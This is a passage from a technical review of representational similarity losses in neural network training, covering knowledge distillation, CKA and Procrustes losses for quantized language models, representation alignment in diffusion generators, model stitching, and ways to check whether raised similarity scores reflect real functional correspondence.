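The average agreement of 50% was inevitable, because whenever a person's choice matched one of the two classifiers, it contradicted the other. One classifier could still have consistently agreed with people more often than the others. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants whose choices followed one classifier's predictions, that classifier agreed with them about 86% of the time. None of the four classifiers came close to this with real people.

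To estimate the general mismatch more fairly, they tested 17 other robust classifiers that had not been used to make the pictures. These agreed with individual people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time. The more robust classifiers did not agree with people significantly more often than the less robust ones.

According to Reznik and colleagues, the mismatch arises because adversarial training constrains a network only in a small neighborhood around each natural picture. The training requires the network's answer to stay the same when such a picture changes very slightly. It gives no direct guidance on where to separate categories farther away, so a network can be entirely robust to these small changes and still draw category boundaries where no person would.

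## Matching a teacher's representations in distillation

In knowledge distillation, a new network (the student) learns from a trained one (the teacher). This is the cleanest test of what a similarity loss transfers because the target is a network instead of a brain, so researchers can run both student and teacher on any input and compare their outputs.

The standard method uses only outputs. For each input, the teacher and the student give every possible answer a score, $z_T$ and $z_S$, and the softmax function $\sigma$ turns the scores into probabilities. The student then minimizes

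$$L_{\text{out}}=\tau^2\,\mathrm{KL}\!\left(\sigma(z_T/\tau)\,\big\|\,\sigma(z_S/\tau)\right),$$

often together with an ordinary loss on the correct labels. The KL divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. A temperature $\tau$ above 1 evens out the probabilities, so the student also learns how the teacher ranks the wrong answers. This loss puts no direct constraint on the hidden layers. Feature distillation adds a similarity loss that does.

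### Losses on hidden layers

Let $X$ hold the teacher's responses to a batch of $n$ inputs and $Y$ the student's. FitNets, a method from 2014, regresses one on the other:

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\frac{1}{n}\,\|X-YB\|_F^2.$$

The linear map $B$ accounts for the difference in width between student and teacher, and training adjusts it together with the student. Refitting $B$ to each batch would give a wide student a perfect fit even if it had learned nothing from the teacher. Training avoids this because it changes $B$ gradually over many batches.

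However, $B$ can hide differences between the student and the teacher. In *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment*, Bhattarai, Amjad and colleagues (2025) prove that a regression loss of zero generally preserves the inner products between stimuli only if $B$ preserves lengths and angles. A student could shrink a distinction to a hundredth of its size, and $B$ could scale it back up. The student's next layer would still receive the shrunken version, because $B$ is used only to compute the loss.

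Other losses compare pairs of inputs and need no map. Similarity-preserving distillation uses

$$L_{\text{sim}}=\frac{1}{n^2}\,\|\hat G_X-\hat G_Y\|_F^2,$$

where $\hat G$ is a Gram matrix with every row scaled to length 1. Li and colleagues' mouse penalty is a close relative. Relational distillation can compare distances instead:

$$L_{\text{rel}}=\sum_{i<j}\ell\!\left(\frac{d^X_{ij}}{\bar d^X}-\frac{d^Y_{ij}}{\bar d^Y}\right).$$

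Here $d_{ij}$ is the distance between the responses to inputs $i$ and $j$, $\bar d$ is the average distance in the batch, and $\ell$ is quadratic for small differences and linear for large ones. A CKA loss is $1-\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)$. All three losses are invariant to rotation, so the student's axes don't have to match the teacher's.

CKA's tolerance of rotations can help in distillation. *Canonical Latent Representations in Conditional Diffusion Models* (2025) distils an image generator and reports that its CKA loss did better than direct feature matching, relational distillation and attention transfer, which matches where in a picture the activations are strong. The paper attributes the advantage to this tolerance, which lets the student learn how the teacher separates classes without copying the teacher's axes.

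### Accuracy and fidelity

A distilled student can succeed in three ways, and it can achieve one without the others. It can be accurate, giving the correct answer. It can be faithful, giving the teacher's answer, errors included. It can also respond as the teacher would to inputs unlike those in training.

In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) distinguished a student's accuracy from its fidelity to the teacher in distillation on outputs. They measured fidelity mainly as agreement, the share of test inputs on which the student's top answer matches the teacher's. Two accurate networks often agree even if neither learned from the other, so agreement needs a baseline. If one network is right on 95% of inputs and the other on 75%, they must agree on at least 70%. Stanton and colleagues therefore also trained students on a different teacher, and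 these students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

With a small network and simple pictures of digits, agreement between student and teacher exceeded 99%. With ResNet-56 image classifiers on CIFAR-100, it stayed below 80%, even though the student had the same architecture as the teacher and could have copied it perfectly. When the training set was small, the students were more accurate than the teacher, which was possible only because they failed to copy it. Adding artificial pictures made the students match the teacher more closely but lowered their accuracy. When the teacher was a group of three networks, which is more accurate than any one of them, the students' accuracy rose as they matched the teacher more closely.

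The failure came mostly from optimization. In a simpler test with ResNet-20, the student agreed with its teacher on only 79% of the training images after the usual 300 passes through them, and on 83% after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started students at weighted averages of random weights and the teacher's final weights. When the teacher's weights made up 25% of the average, the student still got stuck at a poor solution, but at 37.5% it reached nearly 100% agreement.

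Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights raised its CKA with the teacher slightly at three depths, from 0.939, 0.925 and 0.885 to 0.951, 0.937 and 0.890, but test agreement stayed at 77%. So even without a similarity loss to raise CKA, a student can have a CKA of about 0.9 with its teacher and still give a different answer on nearly a quarter of the test pictures.

A later study, *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025), found a similar separation between performance and agreement with the teacher in language models. It distilled models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, again on outputs. Distillation raised the smaller models' average performance by up to 10%. But on six sets of mathematics problems, students that agreed more with the teacher did not do better, and on one set they did clearly worse (rank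 correlation −0.63). The correlations pool students of several sizes, which may explain part of this result.

Ramesh and colleagues also compared the students' written reasoning with the teacher's by counting shared word sequences. Distillation made the reasoning more similar, but this similarity was nearly unrelated to performance. The teacher's outputs still affected performance, since adding strong random noise to them lowered one small student's mathematics score from 56% to 6%.

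### What feature losses add

The results above are for losses on outputs. A feature loss might fix the low fidelity by constraining how the student reaches its answers, but the recent experiments only partly test this because they mostly report accuracy.

Bhattarai and colleagues distilled the 24-layer language model BERT-large into a 6-layer BERT. They matched one layer of the smaller model to one layer of BERT-large using CKA or Procrustes distance. The tasks were judging whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA), whether one sentence follows from another (RTE) and whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC). CoLA scores are correlations multiplied by 100, and the others are accuracies in percent.

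| What trained the student | CoLA | RTE | MRPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing (random baseline) | 0.0 | 50.0 | 68.0 |
| CKA only | 10.7 | 47.3 | 68.3 |
| Procrustes only | 11.9 | 56.3 | 68.3 |
| labels | 51.0 | 61.7 | 81.6 |
| labels and teacher's outputs | 51.5 | 63.9 | 81.3 |
| labels, outputs and CKA | 52.0 | 64.6 | 81.3 |
| labels, outputs and Procrustes | 55.0 | 65.7 | 83.5 |

When either similarity loss was used alone, the student's accuracy was close to chance, a result the researchers call disastrous. This is weak evidence about the student's features, because without labels or teacher outputs, nothing trains its final classifier to use them. The same problem arose in the earlier example of the rotated cats and dogs. Fitting a new classifier to the student's matched layer would show whether that layer contains the information needed for classification.

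Once the other losses had trained the classifier, adding CKA improved results by at most 0.7 points, while adding Procrustes improved them by 1.8 to 3.5. The researchers chose the weighting of the losses from six values and did not report how much results varied between training runs for these tasks, so the exact sizes of these gains are uncertain. In a larger experiment, they distilled a model with 13 billion parameters into one with 1.3 billion and tested it on three sets of instructions outside the training data. Procrustes and CKA differed by at most 0.11 points on a 100-point measure of word overlap.

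They explain the advantage of Procrustes with a theorem in which CKA stays near 1 while the inner products change. Their construction shrinks every response slightly and adds the same component to all of them. But CKA normally centers the responses, which removes that component and leaves only a change of scale. The example therefore changes angles measured from the origin but keeps the distances between stimuli in proportion. A more convincing reason for Procrustes to do better is that CKA gives more weight to large components.

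Neither score accounts for which teacher features affect the output. *What Should Feature Distillation Transfer in LLMs?* (2025) argues that matching every feature can therefore impose constraints unrelated to the teacher's function. Its method, Flex-KD, selects the teacher features that matter most for the task, limited to the number of units in the student, and trains the student's features to correlate with them. It can select features by how much the teacher uses them, rather than by their variance, because the teacher's outputs are available to test each feature.

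### A CKA loss for 4-bit language models

Language models usually store each weight in 16 bits. Rounding the weights to 4 bits saves memory and time but makes the model worse. Engineers can recover some of the lost quality by distillation, with the original model as the teacher and its rounded copy as the student. *Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) added a CKA loss to this distillation.

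They applied it to the outputs of the decoder blocks, the repeated units that make up the model, after each block had finished its computation. In Nemotron 3 Nano, a model with 30 billion parameters, they matched all 52 blocks. They computed CKA between the two models' responses to the words in each batch and averaged the mismatch over blocks. The total loss was

$$L=L_{\text{out}}+w\,L_{\text{CKA}},\qquad w=\frac{L_{\text{out}}}{L_{\text{CKA}}},$$

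where training treats $w$ as a fixed number at each step and then recomputes it. If the output loss is 0.04 and the CKA mismatch is 0.004, for example, $w$ is 10. The gradient of the second term equals $L_{\text{out}}$ times the gradient of $\log L_{\text{CKA}}$, so reducing the mismatch from 0.002 to 0.001 counts as much as reducing it from 0.2 to 0.1. This keeps the pressure up at high CKA, where an ordinary CKA loss has almost nothing left to gain.

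The table compares this with output matching alone for Nemotron and a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The three tests cover competition mathematics, graduate-level science and programming.

| Model and training | Mathematics | Science | Programming | Average CKA | Last-layer CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron, 16-bit teacher | 89.1 | 73.0 | 72.1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 4-bit copy, no training | 85.0 | 71.6 | 68.9 | 0.993 | 0.983 |
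| output loss | 87.9 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 0.958 | 0.740 |
| output and CKA losses | 88.3 | 72.7 | 70.3 | 0.994 | 0.985 |
| Qwen3, 16-bit teacher | 79.6 | 63.2 | 62.2 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4-bit copy, no training | 62.9 | 58.8 | 55.4 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| output loss | 68.5 | 59.5 | 57.9 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| output and CKA losses | 72.3 | 61.1 | 59.8 | 0.99 | 0.97 |

The CKA loss improved the Qwen3 student by 1.6 to 3.8 points over output matching alone. For Nemotron, it added 0.4 points in mathematics and 1.4 in programming, and made no difference in science. In the Qwen3 runs, each training step took 0.5% longer, and peak memory use rose by 7%.

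The untrained copies cast doubt on Tu and colleagues' conclusion that output matching damages the student's internal geometry and that restoring this geometry helps it reason. The untrained Qwen3 copy has an average CKA of 1.00 with its teacher but performs worst of any version. Output training lowered CKA and raised performance, so rounding had evidently caused damage that hardly affects CKA. This may be because a few directions carry most of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen models, as Quemy found, so small errors in all the other directions would barely change the score.

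The CKA loss may instead work by favouring repairs that keep a rounded copy close to the original, out of the many that output training could make. The copy starts with the teacher's units in the teacher's order, and its later layers already work with them. Stanton and colleagues' experiment with averaged weights shows how much a nearby starting point can matter. A student that starts from random weights has to learn the teacher's geometry from scratch, and its later layers have to learn to use it.

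Replacing CKA with direct feature matching, or with a penalty on moving the weights, could test the anchor explanation. The researchers argue that direct matching would be brittle at 4 bits, but they didn't try it. They also didn't repeat the training with different random seeds or report how often the students reproduced the teacher's errors.

A student can also share its weights with its teacher. *MIPIC* (Phung, Vu and colleagues, 2026) trains text-embedding models to produce embeddings whose first few numbers also work as a shorter embedding. The full representation is the teacher and its first part is the student, and a CKA loss on the most important words trains the student to match the teacher. The shortened embeddings did especially well at very small sizes, but the training combines several losses, so the overall result doesn't isolate the effect of CKA.

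### Aligning an image generator with an image encoder

In one widely used application, the teacher performs a different task from the student. A diffusion transformer generates images by learning to remove noise. Representation alignment, or REPA, trains some of its middle-layer responses to match those of an image encoder such as DINOv2, which describes existing images. Both networks divide the image into patches. If $y_k$ is the encoder's response to patch $k$ of the clean image and $h_k$ is the generator's response to the noisy version, after a small trainable network has converted it to the right size, the loss is

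$$L_{\text{REPA}}=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\cos(y_k,h_k).$$

REPA makes generators learn faster and produce better images. Researchers measure image quality with the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators.

*What matters for Representation Alignment* (Singh, Leng and colleagues, 2025) compared 27 encoders and found that an encoder's spatial structure predicted the resulting generator's FID much better than its ImageNet accuracy did. People had assumed that the encoders that recognize objects best would also be best for this purpose. In absolute value, the correlation with FID was 0.26 for ImageNet accuracy and between 0.85 and 0.89 for four measures of spatial structure. The simplest of these measures is the average cosine similarity between nearby patches minus the average for distant ones. One encoder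 with 82.8% accuracy led to an FID of 32.3, while a smaller encoder from the same family, with 53.1% accuracy and better spatial structure, led to a better FID of about 21.

Correlations across encoders could reflect other differences between them, so Singh and colleagues also altered a single encoder. They added increasing amounts of DINOv2's summary of the whole image to every patch. The patches' classification accuracy rose from 70.7% to 78.5%, but FID worsened from 19.2 to 25.4. Adding the same vector to every patch weakens spatial contrast by making the patches more alike. The researchers also made REPA faster across many encoders and model sizes by subtracting part of the patches' average from the target and using a convolution to convert the generator's responses.

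Ji, Quiroga-Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *Supply the Global, Supervise the Local*, show how the two kinds of content enter the loss. With all patch vectors scaled to length 1, and $\bar y$ and $\bar h$ for their averages over the image,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_k y_k^\top h_k=\bar y^\top\bar h+\frac{1}{N}\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^\top(h_k-\bar h).$$

This is the earlier split into class means and deviations, with images in place of classes. For DINOv2, the image average accounts for 0.29 of a perfect similarity of 1. When the researchers trained generators on each part separately, most of the improvement in FID came from the differences between patches.

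The global part was still useful as an input, even though it was not a good target for the similarity loss. Ji and colleagues gave the generator the image average as an extra input and kept the REPA loss. At 400,000 training steps, this lowered FID from 24.4 to 9.3 in a small generator and from 10.0 to 3.5 in a larger one. The generator can't recover the overall content from a very noisy input, and supplying that content also made the patch differences easier to learn. To generate new images, a separate model has to supply the average.

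The loss can also outlast its usefulness. *REPA Works Until It Doesn't* (2025) found that switching it off after 400,000 steps gave better images than leaving it on, while switching it off after 100,000 gave worse ones. The paper compared the gradients of the two losses. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the alignment loss changes the denoising loss by about

$$-\eta\,\langle\nabla L_{\text{REPA}},\nabla L_{\text{denoise}}\rangle.$$

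Early in training, the gradients of the matching loss and the denoising loss point in similar directions, so a step that improves the match also improves denoising. Later the gradients become perpendicular and then opposed, at which point a step that improves the match makes denoising worse. An encoder doesn't need to keep all the detail that a generator must produce, so matching the encoder more closely eventually stops helping. When this happens probably depends on the model and the data.

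### When the function comes along

A close match guarantees shared function if the student uses the teacher's own later layers. Call those layers $T$ and suppose that a change of size $\delta$ in their input changes their output by at most $C\delta$. If $x$ is the teacher's response to an input and $y$ the student's, then

$$\|T(yB)-T(x)\|\le C\,\|yB-x\|.$$

So a small regression error means similar outputs, as long as the map $B$ stays in place. A CKA of 1 guarantees only that a suitable rotation and change of scale exist, and someone still has to find and insert them before the later layers. The bound also holds only for inputs on which the match is close, and it is weak if $C$ is large, because a small error in some directions can then change the output a lot.

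Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026) show in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* that the last condition is easy to overlook. They trained one classifier on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures and another on pictures with added pixels whose color indicated the class. The second did barely better than chance on ordinary pictures. Yet when they stitched its deep layers to the later layers of the first, the combined network agreed closely with the first on pictures with the added pixels. The fitted map only had to translate the second classifier's response to a colored pixel into the response that the first's later layers normally receive for a cat.

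Their alternative, invariance-aware stitching, fits the map on different inputs. For each training picture, they start from random noise and adjust it until the early network responds to it almost as it does to the picture. They then fit the map so that the stitched network's outputs on these artificial inputs match the later network's own outputs on them, and test the stitched network on real pictures. If the two networks rely on different cues, the later network will respond differently to the artificial input than to the original picture, and the map will learn the wrong correspondence.

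With this test, agreement between the ordinary classifier and the one that used colored pixels quickly fell to chance in deeper layers. Classifiers that differed only in their starting weights lost much less agreement. When the researchers used the correct labels as targets instead, stitching worked nearly as well as before, so the artificial inputs still carried the information that the early network used. The new test also revealed differences between adversarially trained and ordinary classifiers, which ordinary stitching had suggested are interchangeable on clean pictures.

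Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has a perfect standard for functional similarity, and they tested only image classifiers. But in the pixel experiment they knew which cues each network used, so it is clear that ordinary stitching was too lenient there.

Matching layers is most likely to transfer the teacher's function when the student starts near the teacher's weights or keeps the teacher's later layers, and when both models rely on the same cues. The 4-bit students start near the teacher's weights. When a student learns its own later layers from random weights, a similarity loss controls at most the geometry of its representations on the training inputs, and the student has to learn the function from labels or the teacher's outputs. Even then, the student may rely on texture where the teacher relies on shape, in which case the two would agree on ordinary images but disagree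 on a picture of a cat with an elephant's skin.

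## Choosing and checking a similarity loss

Anyone who trains a network on a similarity score has to choose the score and then check what the network learned some other way, because the score is no longer independent evidence.

### Which scores track behavior

A score is a better candidate for a loss if networks that score as similar also behave alike. In *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence*, Bo, Soni and colleagues (2024) tested eight scores for this on 19 vision networks and 20 sets of pictures, ranging from silhouettes of ImageNet objects to faces and flowers. For each set, they fitted a linear classifier to each network's second-to-last layer and recorded which pictures the classifiers got wrong and which classes they confused. They then correlated the networks' behavioral similarity with their representational similarity on each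 score.

Procrustes agreed best with behavior, with an average correlation of 0.70, followed by linear CKA (0.66), RSA (0.53), regression (0.30) and plain CCA (0.22). Bo and colleagues attribute regression's low value to its flexible map, which lets a trained network predict an untrained network's responses well even though the two behave very differently.

The high correlations partly reflect that same coarse difference. At least four of the networks were untrained, so at least 60 of the 171 pairs combined a trained network with an untrained one, and Procrustes separates those two groups especially well. Bo and colleagues also fitted their own classifiers, so they credited each network with information that its output layer might never use.

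*ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2025) is a broader benchmark of 24 scores on image classifiers, language models and graph networks, which process linked items such as papers that cite one another. No score was best for all three. Linear CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and 11th for graphs, while Procrustes ranked in the top half for all three. The best score for vision was Jaccard similarity, which few people use. It compares each picture's nearest neighbors in the two systems.

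The table gives the benchmark's results for one image classifier, a ResNet18 trained on 100 ImageNet classes. The first and last rows are correlations. The other rows measure how well a score separates groups of networks trained differently, with 1 meaning perfect separation.

| Difference to detect | CKA | Procrustes | RSA | Regression | Jaccard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| outputs of two training runs | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
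| correct or random training labels | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| reliance on an artificial shortcut | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| how heavily the training pictures were altered | 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| distance between layers | 0.87 | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

All five scores detect a network that relies on the shortcut, but none predicts well how much the outputs of two training runs will differ. The networks in that row differ only in their random seed. A researcher who tunes a similarity loss also compares networks that differ fairly little, so a correlation of around 0.3 may be more realistic than 0.7.

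A measure can also rank well on average and still have a serious weakness. CKA ranked first for language, but in the benchmark's example for BERT it scored only 0.38 at detecting shortcuts, while Jaccard similarity scored 0.64.

These studies are consistent with the finding that CKA is easy to raise without improving anything else, because neither included networks trained on the scores it tested. Training on a similarity loss can break the usual link between geometry and behavior, as in causal Goodhart. The studies' rankings are a reasonable guide to which score to try first, but they can't show that the score is still reliable for a network trained to raise it.

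Procrustes and NBS give small components more weight than CKA does, so they seem like better defaults when those components are reliable, while CKA seems safer when the small components are mostly noise. Procrustes also did slightly better than CKA in Bo and colleagues' comparison, but it requires a singular value decomposition at every training step, while CKA requires only matrix products.

### Other choices in the loss

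Several failures have a partial remedy in the design of the loss, but each remedy gives something up.

| Design choice | Failure it addresses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| use debiased CKA | unrelated responses score high in small batches | estimates still vary between batches |
| subtract each category's average response from both systems | the score rewards categories the network already learns from labels | real agreement about categories no longer counts |
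| penalize departures from a frozen copy of the network | a naive fit to human judgments lowered few-shot accuracy by 20 points | the network can learn less from the target |
| use a score without a fitted map | the map improves while the network stays the same | differences between individual brains count as errors |
| switch the loss off partway through training | an image generator got worse when its alignment loss stayed on | someone has to find the right moment |

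*Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* already combines the frozen copy with two alternative targets, one estimated from the judgments of people in general and the other adapted to the person whose brain responses the network predicts. Comparing the two resulting networks is a useful control, because if both improve equally, the improvement doesn't depend on anything particular to that person.

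None of these choices stops a network from raising its score with idle units, which have no effect on its output. One remedy is to compute the score on the weighted sums that the next layer receives instead of on the units' own responses. Idle, duplicated and rescaled units would then not affect the score, because they leave those sums unchanged. But training could still raise the score by adding idle units to the next layer. The remedy is complete only where the weighted sums are the network's final outputs, which few people would expect to resemble visual cortex.

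### Checks that can fail when the score is high

A check is most useful if it can change while the optimized score stays the same. For a model trained with a CKA loss, a regression score without a penalty is a weak check on geometry, because it is invariant to even more transformations than CKA. Soft matching is a better check, because it can detect a rotation, which leaves CKA unchanged.

Other checks measure parts of the geometry that CKA barely weights. Feather and colleagues distinguish global scores such as CKA and RSA, which use the distances between all stimuli, from local ones such as mutual nearest neighbors. This local score is the average share of a stimulus's $k$ closest stimuli that two systems have in common, and it also ignores rotations. The naive fit to human judgments kept only 12% of nearest neighbors, so this score would have detected the damage.

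Small components need a separate check. Cloos and colleagues measured how well the model predicts each of the target's principal components:

$$R_i^2=1-\frac{\|(X-YB)\,v_i\|^2}{\|Xv_i\|^2}.$$

Here $v_i$ is the direction of the target's component $i$, and $B$ is a regression map. For a trained network, it is best to fit $B$ on one set of pictures and compute $R_i^2$ on another. Each component then gets its own $R_i^2$, however small its variance. With repeated recordings, each component can also have its own noise ceiling, and failing to predict a component whose ceiling is near zero shouldn't count against the network.

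The test pictures also must not have been used in any step that involved a choice. Mehta and Bonner chose each network's best layer on one set of pictures and reported its RSA score on another. They estimated uncertainty by resampling the second set 1,000 times with participants and training seeds held fixed, so their intervals show how much a score would vary with other pictures, but not with other people or training runs. For a similarity loss, the training runs can matter more. In the EEG experiment, the seed accounted for over half of the variation.

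### Decision variable correlation

Different pictures can be difficult for two equally accurate classifiers. Decision variable correlation, the measure used earlier to compare adversarially trained networks with macaques, can detect this difference. To compare two systems on boats and cars, for example, *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* first reduces each system's responses to 25 principal components and finds the axis that best separates the two categories. A picture's position on this axis is its decision variable. If a boat is close to the midpoint, the system's responses barely distinguish it from a car.

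The method then correlates the two systems' positions separately for boats and for cars, and averages the results over all pairs of categories. Correlating boats and cars together would give a high value for any two accurate systems, because both would place the boats at one end and the cars at the other.

On macaque recordings with eight object categories, the correlation between two monkeys was 0.63 in V4, 0.41 in inferior temporal cortex and 0.57 for both areas together. The correlation between the monkeys and 43 networks trained on ImageNet averaged 0.29, and more accurate networks tended to have lower values. Networks trained on larger datasets averaged 0.24. So this measure still separates networks from brains, whereas on regression scores the best networks already match or exceed the similarity between brains.

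Because recordings are noisy, the method splits each system's units into two halves and computes a decision variable from each. It then divides the average correlation between the systems by the average correlation within them:

$$\rho_{\text{corrected}}=\frac{r_{\text{cross}}}{r_{\text{self}}}.$$

Both $r_{\text{cross}}$ and $r_{\text{self}}$ are geometric means. Suppose the correlation between the systems, $r_{\text{cross}}$, is 0.25, the monkey's halves correlate at 0.60 and the network's at 0.95. Then $r_{\text{self}}=\sqrt{0.60\times0.95}\approx0.75$, and the corrected value, $r_{\text{cross}}/r_{\text{self}}$, is 0.33. If training lowered the correlation between the network's halves to 0.60 and left $r_{\text{cross}}$ unchanged, the corrected value would rise to 0.42 even though the network agreed no better with the monkey. A network's responses contain no measurement noise, so its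 halves may differ because they carry different information. Researchers should therefore report $r_{\text{cross}}$ and both systems' reliabilities alongside the ratio.

Cohen's kappa, a common alternative, measures how often two systems are right or wrong on the same pictures, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. If their accuracies differ by $d$, kappa can't exceed

$$\frac{(1-d)^2}{1+d^2}.$$

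A difference of 10 percentage points in accuracy between the network and the monkey limits kappa to 0.80, and a difference of 30 points limits it to 0.45. A similarity loss that changes a network's accuracy can therefore change kappa even if the network's errors become no more like the monkey's. Decision variable correlation is much less sensitive to accuracy and to a general preference for one answer.

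A network's decision variable correlation could rise without any of its answers changing, because the fitted axis can draw on any unit in the layer, including those that don't affect the output. Taking the decision variable from the network's own outputs, as the difference between its scores for "boat" and "car", would prevent this. The published results are also limited to two monkeys and about 100 neurons from each.

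### Transplanting activations

A causal test puts part of one network's internal state into another and observes what the second network does. Grant (2025), in *Model Alignment Search*, learns a rotation $Q$ for each network (with a change of scale) that gathers the dimensions relevant to its behavior into the first few coordinates. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the states of two networks of equal width, the transplant replaces $h_B$ with

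$$h_B^{\text{new}}=Q_B^{-1}\big[(I-D)\,Q_Bh_B+D\,Q_Ah_A\big],$$

where $D$ keeps the first few coordinates and sets the others to zero. Network B then continues from this mixed state. If the two networks encode the relevant information in the same way, B should now behave as A's state implies. The method trains the rotations on transplants in both directions and within each network, and reports the accuracy of the worst direction.

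Grant tested this on small networks that read a series of symbols and had to produce the same number of responses. Transplants worked well between recurrent networks with different starting weights but poorly between recurrent networks and Transformers, even though CKA and RSA gave fairly high values for the same hidden states. Earlier work showed that this is because the recurrent network carries a running count from step to step, while the Transformer recounts at each step, so changing its state at one step doesn't change what it does later.

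Ordinary stitching was a less demanding test than Model Alignment Search, which needed about four dimensions to transfer behavior that stitching transferred almost perfectly through a map of rank 2. Stitching replaces the receiving network's whole state, so the map needs to produce only one workable state for each behavior. The map can also draw on information that the first network contains but doesn't use, so stitching could count idle copies of a teacher's units toward a network's similarity score. A two-way transplant should avoid this problem, because putting new values into idle units doesn't change the network's answers.

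Researchers can't routinely transplant a network's state into a monkey's cortex, so Grant proposes a variant for systems that they can only record. It trains the rotations so that the state after a transplant resembles a recorded state that accompanied the intended behavior. When Grant treated one of two artificial networks as inaccessible in training, this worked better than stitching. But Grant could check the result only because the network was in fact accessible, and checking it in a real brain would require stimulating neurons. Most of the tests used very simple tasks, and the method may not remove all irrelevant activity.

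### Does combining scores help?

Wu, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems*, combined seven scores to compare 35 vision networks. They measured how well each score separated families of networks with the same type of architecture and training. Their measure, $d'$, is the average similarity within families minus the average similarity between families, divided by the typical standard deviation.

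| Score | $d'$ |
|---|---|
| RSA | 3.95 |
| linear CKA | 3.91 |
| soft matching | 3.59 |
| Procrustes | 2.96 |
| regression | 2.09 |
| all seven, fused | 12.42 |

Fusion treats each score as a graph whose links connect similar networks. It repeatedly updates each graph using the others, which strengthens links that several scores share and weakens isolated ones. Averaging the scores didn't produce this improvement. Fusion also separated areas of the human visual cortex much better than any single score did.

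This is useful for sorting existing networks, but it is weaker evidence that fusion would make a better loss. Strengthening links among neighbors is likely to tighten any clusters already in the data, which would raise $d'$ by itself. A network's fused similarity to a brain would also depend on which other networks were in the comparison. A score that separates families well may not detect differences in behavior, since Bo and colleagues found that behavioral measures separated convolutional networks from Transformers poorly, with a $d'$ of at most 0.61. Wu and colleagues say that researchers still need the individual scores to see which properties produce a similarity.

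Adding a second score to a loss helps only if the network can't satisfy both scores in the same undesirable way. Cloos and colleagues' joint optimization suggests that adding CKA to a Procrustes loss would help little.

Idle units are a blind spot that many scores share. Suppose again that a layer has nothing in common with the target and gains an idle copy of the target's units, scaled by $c$. If the layer and the target start with the same variance, NBS becomes

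$$\mathrm{NBS}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+c^2}}.$$

At $c=10$, both NBS and CKA exceed 0.99, and unpenalized regression predicts the target perfectly at any $c$ above zero. An average of the three would therefore be nearly perfect, even though the network's answers are unchanged. Increasing $c$ does not raise the correlation version of soft matching. If the layer originally had as many units as the target, one copy raises that score only to 0.5, and nine copies would raise it to 0.9. Adding soft matching to the loss would therefore make this trick require more copies, but would not rule it out.

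All these scores also use the same list of stimuli, so any regularity in that list can affect all of them. *Beyond Object-Level Alignment* (2026) proposes testing whether brains and networks preserve the same transformations, not only whether they represent the same objects similarly. For example, one could rotate an object and check whether both systems' responses change in corresponding ways. A network that relies on texture might match the brain on a fixed set of photographs and still fail this test.

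### A worked evaluation plan

Suppose a team wants to train an object classifier with a CKA loss on recordings from inferior temporal cortex. The recordings come from two monkeys that saw 3,200 pictures, 400 from each of eight categories, with each picture shown about 50 times. The classifier also learns these categories from other pictures as part of its ordinary task, so its outputs can supply decision variables.

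The team divides the recorded pictures before training anything.

| Pictures | Use |
|---|---|
| 1,600 from six categories | the similarity loss, with monkey A's responses |
| 400 more from the same categories | choosing the layer and the loss weight $\lambda$ |
| 400 more from the same categories | final test |
| all 800 from the other two categories | final test |

Monkey B's responses appear only in the final test. The team then trains networks towards five targets.

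| Target of the similarity loss | What the comparison isolates |
|---|---|
| none | the overall effect of a similarity loss |
| monkey A's responses | – |
| the same responses, shuffled within each category | agreement about individual pictures |
| the same responses, shuffled among all pictures | any correct information about the pictures |
| another network's features, with noise added to match the recordings | information that comes specifically from the brain |

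For each of the four targets that involve a similarity loss, the team tries four values of $\lambda$ with three seeds each, for a total of 48 trial runs. It keeps the largest value that lowers recognition accuracy by at most one percentage point. It then trains ten new networks for each of the five targets, 50 in all, using the same ten sets of starting weights for each target so that it can compare networks in pairs. Every target needs the same search because a control with a badly chosen $\lambda$ would make the monkey data look better than they are.

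Three explanations predict different results for the networks trained on monkey A. In the table, "controls" are networks trained on the shuffled responses or on the other network's features.

| Final measure | Correspondence | Generic regularization | Gamed score |
|---|---|---|---|
| debiased CKA with monkey B | higher than in all controls | no higher than in controls | may be higher |
| prediction of monkey B's small but reliable components | better than in all controls | no better than in controls | usually no better |
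| decision variable correlation with monkey B, from the network's own outputs | closer to the value between the monkeys | no closer than in controls | unchanged |
| accuracy on corrupted pictures | may rise more than in controls | rises about as much in controls | unchanged or lower |
| deleting the directions that best predict monkey A | changes the answers and removes any gain in accuracy | leaves most of the gain | hardly changes the answers |

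Removing any large part of a layer will do some harm, so the team should compare the deletion test with a baseline that deletes other directions carrying the same variance. The reference value for decision variable correlation also has to come from the right brain area. In the published recordings, the correlation was 0.41 for inferior temporal cortex, so the combined value of 0.57 would be too high a standard. For every measure, the team reports the raw score, the noise ceiling and their ratio.

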